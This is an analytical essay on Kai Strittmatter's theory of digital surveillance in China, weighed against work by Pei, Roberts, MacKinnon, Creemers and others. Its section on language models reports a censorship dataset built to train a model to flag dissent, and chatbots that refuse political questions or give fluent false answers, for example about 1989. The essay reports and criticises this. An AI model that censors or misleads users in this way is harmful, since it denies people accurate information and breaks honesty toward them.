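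Scholars disagree about why the grand version never arrived. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, argued in China Leadership Monitor that local governments differ too much in money and skill to build an integrated system quickly. Backer (2025), in a commentary on the March guidelines, blames officials who fought each other for control of the data. Brussee thinks the Party has no need to score a population that mostly behaves, because it has covert tools for suppressing the dissidents it cares about. If Brussee is right, that weakens the panopticon argument as well as the forecast, because the argument assumes that the Party gains by making everyone feel watched.

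Brussee finds that belief in the score appears in European parliaments and in online commentary outside China, where it does nothing to discipline Chinese citizens. This weakens a reply Strittmatter could make, that the score doesn't have to exist as long as people believe in it.

### Blacklists and the 17 million

The travel bans are real, but they come from a court blacklist rather than a citizen score. China's Supreme People's Court has published the list since 2013, and it names people who fail to carry out court judgments, typically by not paying a debt. People on the list can't buy tickets for planes or high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Strittmatter told getAbstract that people were on this list "due to an insufficient ranking", which mixes up two separate systems.

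He also told *Fresh Air* that the system had banned more than 17 million people from flying in 2018. China's National Public Credit Information Centre reported 17.46 million refusals of plane tickets that year and 5.47 million of high-speed rail tickets. The centre counts occasions (*renci*), so a debtor who tried to book five flights adds five to the total. Strittmatter had been more accurate in 2019, when he told getAbstract that people "were blocked more than 20 million times". That number is probably the sum of the two totals, although he applied it only to international flights.

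Blacklists can still serve political ends. Kühnreich reported that the travel bans also affected people accused of spreading false information about terrorism, an offence officials can interpret broadly. The 2025 guidelines add a blacklist for the internet sector and call for credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers. Blacklists are the part of social credit that survived with its penalties intact, and they could grow in the direction Strittmatter feared.

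### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The best evidence that AI helps the Party is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a *Quarterly Journal of Economics* study by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of almost three million government procurement contracts with news-based data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

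It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble buy more cameras. The economists therefore looked at the weather, which local officials don't control. People protest more when the weather is suitable, but this increase was smaller in areas that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies gained too, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract.

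This supports Strittmatter's claim, made years before anyone had such data, that the technology strengthens the Party. It isn't much evidence of internalised control, because cameras might reduce protest either by making people afraid or by helping the police find and arrest organisers before a crowd forms. The study measures street protests, and there would be fewer of them in either case.

Strittmatter warned that pandemic health apps would lead to "the normalization of high-tech surveillance". The apps gave each user a coloured code, and a red code barred them from trains and public buildings and could mean quarantine. In spring 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors set out in June for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, many found that their codes had turned red although they had no link to any infection. City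 investigators later counted 1,317 such depositors and punished five officials.

Strittmatter's warning was sound, since within about two years officials had turned a public health tool against protesters. But the red code only stopped people who had already decided to protest, and its use was so blatant that it caused national outrage. In July hundreds of depositors gathered in Zhengzhou anyway, and men in plain clothes beat them.

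### Language models

Strittmatter wrote before chatbots were in general use, when automatic censorship depended heavily on lists of forbidden words, which puns like the river crab could get past. Language models are much better at recognising what a sentence means. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, built to help a language model flag sensitive material. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and an old saying, "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter," which can hint at a leader's downfall. TechCrunch couldn't establish who had made the dataset.

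If software can read and understand every message, the police really can monitor everyone's messages all the time. People would then have good reason to believe they are being watched, and the Party would depend less on bluff. It is unclear how far this has gone. Liyanage notes in *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of the software platforms that run Chinese smart cities, that there has been hardly any research on how the country's AI surveillance is built.

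Researchers know more about how Chinese models answer users' questions. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The model's origin mattered more than the language of the question, so training on the censored Chinese internet probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested, and the rates may have changed.

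Users can tell from a chatbot's refusal that they have reached a forbidden subject, much as they can from a missing word on WeChat. But a student who asks about 1989 and gets a fluent but false answer has no particular reason to feel watched or to look further. In this respect the chatbots fit Strittmatter's chapter on forgetting better than his panopticon, which only works on people who know that someone may be watching.

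## How does his account differ from those of other analysts?

Most analysts of China agree with Strittmatter that the Party has tightened its control under Xi and uses digital technology to do so. They disagree about what exerts most of this control, how complete it is, and whether it works through belief, fear, convenience or limited access to information. Strittmatter thinks the Party exerts it with the help of AI, mostly through fear that people internalize, and that its control could become almost complete.

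### Steering the economy with data

"Digital Leninism" was at first as much about the economy as about surveillance. Heilmann (2017), in *Big Data reshapes China's approach to governance*, named economic planning before "societal control". Andrew Browne (2017) explained the reasoning in a Wall Street Journal column. Central planners had always worked with crude targets. When Soviet officials set a quota for chandeliers in tons, for example, they got chandeliers too heavy to hang. Xi hoped that data from companies would let regulators watch credit and investment in real time, catch fraud and prevent bubbles. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, compared big data to a CT scan and predicted that the planned economy would "get bigger and bigger".

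None of this requires citizens to feel watched. A regulator who can see a company's payments learns what he needs even if nobody at the company has thought about surveillance. The plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to obedience. Browne mentions that officials may collect more data than they can analyse, or interfere so much in technology companies that the founders lose their enthusiasm.

Heilmann was also thinking about society. He told Sidney Leng, in *In China, big data is watching you*, that social credit went beyond Orwell because its constant updates made it "a perfect kind of control mechanism". In a talk quoted in ChinaSource's *Digital Leninism*, he expected scores for "every market participant", including all citizens. So he was wrong about social credit in much the same way as Strittmatter, and MERICS, the institute he once led, later corrected that account. Strittmatter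 also considers the economy, since he thinks prosperity helps people accept surveillance. But the economic half of digital Leninism could succeed even if his claim about people's minds is wrong.

The political scientist Jennifer Lind makes a newer argument about China's economy in a book whose title includes the phrase "reinvented tyranny", which is close to Strittmatter's German title. Lind argues that the Party has kept the conditions for innovation while using only "low-intensity repression". The reviewer for China Books Review doubted both points in June 2026. Lind acknowledges that Xi's habit of treating everything as a security matter is starting to stifle innovation, and "low-intensity" is an odd description of a state whose crackdown in Xinjiang, according to the United Nations, may have amounted to crimes against humanity. Strittmatter's account of Xinjiang is clearly better.

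### Older ideas behind the internet policy

Rogier Creemers (2017), in *Cyber-Leninism*, traces China's internet policy to ideas much older than Xi. Imperial officials believed that society would be harmonious if everyone understood and performed their duties. They sent criers from village to village to remind people of their morals, and producing "devilish books" was a capital crime. Leninism inherited the belief that only those who understand the correct doctrine may rule, but removed one check on rulers. Under the emperors, a loyal official could criticise a bad ruler by appealing to Heaven, which stood above the throne, whereas a Leninist party recognises no authority above its leadership.

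Creemers also describes a cycle, repeated since 1949, in which the leaders leave some room for criticism, intellectuals use it eagerly, and the leaders then silence them. It happened in the Hundred Flowers movement of 1956–57, at the Democracy Wall in 1979, and in 1986 and 1989. He suggests that the internet followed the same pattern "in slow motion". If so, the Weibo years were another period of openness that was always likely to end, and Xi matters less than Strittmatter thinks. This view has some support, because the authorities began reorganising internet control in 2011, the year before Xi took over.

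Strittmatter could answer that openings recurred in the past, but that the new technology may prevent the next one. It is too early to tell, because only thirteen years have passed since the crackdown on Weibo's best-known commentators, and twenty passed between Tiananmen and the launch of Weibo.

Creemers doubts that the panopticon is still the right image. He borrows the word "panspectron" for a system that gathers data, analyses it and uses the results to intervene. Such a system can nudge people towards compliance or make an action impossible. The red health codes that stopped bank depositors from travelling to Zhengzhou, for example, worked on people who had not been deterred.

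### Is it totalitarian?

Rebecca MacKinnon's *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond* (2010) described the system that Xi inherited. One party stayed in control while people argued online about the country's problems. Officials followed the arguments and sometimes changed a policy. Internet users felt freer than they had a decade earlier, but they had no guaranteed rights, and the state jailed anyone it considered too threatening. The system controlled enough people to keep anyone from organising an opposition, though it didn't "control everybody all of the time".

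MacKinnon also uses the political scientist Yongnian Zheng's distinction between "voice" and "exit". Voice means asking the government to put something right, and reform-minded officials may find such complaints useful. Exit means calling for the end of one-party rule or for a region's independence, and the whole leadership unites against people who do so. A lot of online complaint is therefore not a sign that the Party is losing control. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) goes further and calls the apparent volatility "a carefully staged illusion". That claim is hard to test, since any amount of dissent would fit it.

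John Naughton reviewed Strittmatter's book for the *Observer* in June 2019 and called it the best-informed account yet of the change from MacKinnon's networked authoritarianism to something worse. In *Networked totalitarianism*, Naughton says an authoritarian regime has fairly limited aims. It may hold managed elections, and it puts the state above individual freedom. A totalitarian regime bans opposition parties, restricts opposition and has "an extremely high degree of control over public and private life".

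China already had no legal opposition long before Xi, so only the last part of this definition can describe a change under him. The evidence for such a change in public life is good. Open debate on Weibo shrank, and Esarey and Han (2024), in *The Xi Jinping Effect*, list arrests of activists and rights lawyers among the ways the space for politics has narrowed.

In private life, however, Naughton's word fits Xinjiang, and arguably the pandemic lockdowns, much better than it fits ordinary life in Shanghai. Strittmatter writes that the Party wants to "creep back into every crack of people's lives", and The China Project mentions one of his examples, an app for Party members that records every minute they spend studying Xi's thought. In Xinjiang the Party has gone much further, with police forms that asked Uighurs how often they prayed and whom they knew abroad. Elsewhere there is little evidence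 of such control, and Chen and Yang's Beijing students showed little sign of it. During the pandemic the state decided when millions of people could leave their homes, but it gave up that power in December 2022.

Total control would also require officials to do as they are told. Elizabeth Perry (2024), in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, explains that political scientists had long called the system "fragmented authoritarianism", because ministries and provinces bargained with the centre and evaded its orders. Xi wants what Perry calls "fused authoritarianism", with one leader and a disciplined Party. Dali Yang, whose book on the Wuhan outbreak she reviews, found plenty of the old fragmentation. Wuhan's mayor was hoping for promotion, which gave him a reason to silence doctors, and the head of China's disease control centre learned of the new virus from social media.

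Esarey and Han note that some scholars prefer to call Xi's China "post-totalitarian". The word usually describes regimes like the late Soviet Union, which kept the institutions of total control after most people had stopped believing in them. It would fit poorly with Strittmatter's claim that propaganda persuades people, but quite well with his claim that it intimidates them.

### Friction instead of fear

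Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, offers the most direct challenge to the idea that people police themselves. In *Censored* (2018) she distinguishes three kinds of censorship. Fear deters people from saying or reading something because they know the penalty. Friction makes information slightly harder to get, through a blocked site, a slow page or a missing search result. Flooding buries information under other material. In *Molly Roberts on Censored*, she told Sarah Chen (2020) that fear has a serious drawback for a government because people must know what they are not supposed to know. The authorities therefore aim fear mainly at journalists and others with large audiences. For everyone else a small "tax on information" is enough, since most people are busy and not very interested in politics.

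Roberts's best evidence comes from a case where censorship was too obvious. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the government blocked Instagram. VPN downloads rose, although a ban that visible should have deterred ordinary users if they had been afraid. Stanford's APARC reports in *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* that the new users soon moved from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites. Downloads also rose after a chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, when people urgently wanted information. Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel" of friction.

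The Party can't easily use both a panopticon and friction on the same person for the same subject, because a panopticon works best when everybody knows about it and friction works best when nobody notices it. But it can use them on different people, and Strittmatter's own examples fall into these two groups. The commentators arrested in 2013 had good reason to be afraid, while the high school students who used VPNs only to follow celebrities weren't looking for politics.

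Strittmatter could reply that friction depends on fear, because frightened writers publish less and leave everyone else with less to find. That seems right, but it implies that self-censorship is the habit of a fairly small group rather than of everyone. Roberts acknowledged a limit to her own evidence, telling Chen that her book measures access to information and that she can't say much about how censorship affects opinions or actions.

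### Where Xi fits among dictators

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern rulers have given up mass terror. Their book *Spin Dictators* covers men such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary, who fake democratic procedures and manipulate the news to make themselves popular. This resembles Strittmatter's claim that terror has moved out of sight, but Guriev and Treisman don't count Xi as a spin dictator. The book's website calls him a master of "hi tech repression" and mentions him alongside "fear dictators" such as Kim Jong-un of North Korea.

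That placement makes sense. A spin dictator wants people to believe in his elections, but by Strittmatter's account Chinese citizens consider theirs a farce. A spin dictator also tries to hide his violence, but the Party put prisoners' confessions on television. According to The Political Quarterly, Guriev and Treisman associate the older type of dictator with violent repression and attempts at comprehensive control of public communication, and Xi's China has both.

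Guriev and Treisman mostly agree with Strittmatter on China. They differ from him more on the general direction of dictatorship, but one of their own examples has since changed. Vladimir Putin began as a spin dictator, but Guriev says in Project Syndicate that Putin went back to fear and crude repression when his 2022 invasion of Ukraine went wrong. Rulers who have stopped using terror can evidently return to it, so Strittmatter is right to keep it in his account even where visitors can't see it.

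### People who watch other people

Minxin Pei thinks outsiders pay too much attention to surveillance technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2024) he attributes the Party's success to its organisation and informants, most of which it had long before it had good cameras. In the 1980s, local police often couldn't photograph a crime scene. Perry quotes his conclusion that China comes close to what Orwell described "because it has the human infrastructure needed to make good use of these tools".

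In WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), Pei estimates that local authorities have about 15 or 16 million informants, apart from those the police recruit. The police like to recruit taxi drivers, cleaners and parking attendants because they see a lot of people. Universities recruit students to report on professors and classmates, and may reward them with Party membership or a place in graduate school. Pei says only about 3% of the informants' reports concern known enemies of the state. Roughly 70% are about everyday matters such as house prices and unemployment, and most of the rest cover reactions to government policy.

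The police also keep watch lists, which Pei estimates contain about 15 million people, or around 1% of the population. He thinks the system works because it concentrates on this small group and would break down if it targeted everybody. Strittmatter could accept the number and still say that the other 99% don't know whether they are on a list. Informants can produce the same uncertainty as cameras, since a student who doesn't know which classmate is reporting has a reason to be careful with all of them. Strittmatter describes this kind of mutual watching in Rongcheng, where his hosts told him proudly that residents filmed one another's offences.

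But another of Pei's figures fits poorly with the idea of internalised control. The average informant delivers only 0.4 pieces of information over the period that the local reports cover, so at least 60% deliver nothing. Pei attributes this to people signing up because they can't safely refuse. A taxi driver who says no, for example, may lose his licence. Many then quietly avoid spying on their neighbours. They obey when an official is present and stop when he leaves, which is roughly the opposite of what Strittmatter's theory predicts.

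### Safety and convenience

*Wall Street Journal* reporters Josh Chin and Liza Lin published *Surveillance State* in 2022. Chin says in The China Project's *The age of state surveillance* that the system has a terrifying "stick" but also "a pretty appealing carrot", a safer and more convenient life. Lin had assumed all state surveillance was sinister until she visited Hangzhou, near Shanghai. The city's population had roughly tripled to almost 11 million while its road network stayed much the same, and she met residents who were glad of what cameras and data could do for them.

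Strittmatter grants much of this where he draws on Huxley, but he tends to see the benefits as bait, while Chin and Lin treat them as things people can reasonably want. Someone who likes the cameras because they shorten his drive to work isn't necessarily afraid of them and has no particular reason to censor himself.

Lin also found that people outside Xinjiang were "pretty much oblivious" to what was happening there, because of propaganda and the Great Firewall. The camps can't frighten people who think they are schools, so in the rest of China the background terror Strittmatter describes has to come from cases closer to home.

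The two reporters also support Strittmatter's description of Xinjiang as a laboratory. Chin saw a method from Xinjiang used in Beijing in early 2020, when his apartment complex closed all but one of its entrances and gave residents passes to go in and out. Lin thinks that experience in Xinjiang helped the authorities introduce pandemic controls more quickly.

They are more cautious than Strittmatter about surveillance exports. In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni wanted a surveillance system after a popular singer, Bobi Wine, became a threat to him. Huawei had already given him a few cameras, but a Canadian company also bid for the contract. China's ambassador helped with the sale, and Ugandan police visited the Ministry of Public Security in Beijing before the deal went through. Chin concludes that Beijing wants other countries to accept such surveillance as normal and doesn't much care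 how each buyer uses it.

| Account | What does the controlling | What it works through | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strittmatter | The Party, with AI | Mainly internalised fear, also belief and pleasure | Potentially almost complete |
| Digital Leninism | Regulators with data | Information about firms and citizens | Very broad in ambition |
| Cyber-Leninism | The Party, with older ideas and new data | Doctrine, nudges and blocked actions | Comes and goes in cycles |
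| Networked authoritarianism | The state and internet companies | Limited information, with some room to complain | Enough to stop an opposition |
| *Censored* | Censors and platforms | Inconvenience and distraction; fear for a few | Porous, weak in a crisis |
| *The Sentinel State* | Party organisation and informants | Prevention and fear | Close for about 1% of people |
| *Surveillance State* | The state and technology companies | Fear in Xinjiang, convenience elsewhere | Uneven between regions |

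### The protests of November 2022

The protests against China's "zero-Covid" policy are a good test of these theories, because they began when surveillance was at its densest. Besides using the health codes, the authorities had divided cities into "grids" of about 1,000 people, each with a full-time attendant. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed lockdown barriers had kept the victims from escaping, and crowds gathered in several cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. In Shanghai a few called on Xi to step down.

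With millions of informants reporting on the public mood, the government should have seen the anger coming. Pei told WBUR that Xi wanted no disorder before the Party congress in October, which gave him a third term, and that the people around him probably didn't want to tell him how bad things were. Roberts describes the general problem as part of the "dictator's dilemma," in which a government learns less the more people fear to speak. Strittmatter had also called the rigidity of one-man rule a weakness, but his theory of control deals less with how silence can mislead the people who impose it.

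Pei also best explains how the crowds could form. The police were watching known threats, and the protesters weren't on their lists. Internalised control is a poor explanation of this stage, since the protesters had lived under intense surveillance for almost three years and came out anyway. The lockdowns had probably weakened the reason to behave, because people who followed every rule were stuck at home like everyone else.

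The protesters knew they were being watched. Many wore masks and hoodies to defeat facial recognition, but they brought their phones. Police used location data to work out who had been in the area and then visited them. In this case, police used technology for much of the work that Pei usually credits to informants. The threat of being seen had not kept the protesters at home, but police could still identify them afterwards, as in Creemers's panspectron.

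Pei says that the authorities crushed the protests within 48 hours and arrested most of the participants. He gives no number, and "most" may be too strong. The government also abandoned zero-Covid within about a week. The weak economy was another reason, but the outcome fits MacKinnon's account surprisingly well, because the Party gave way on lockdowns and punished people for protesting. The sudden reopening was also a disaster, and Pei estimates that it killed 1.5 to 2 million people.

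Strittmatter could point out, perhaps rightly, that the streets soon went quiet and that the police visits gave many people a new reason to be careful. But quiet streets alone wouldn't show that these people had internalised the Party's control, because some may just have learned to leave their phones at home.
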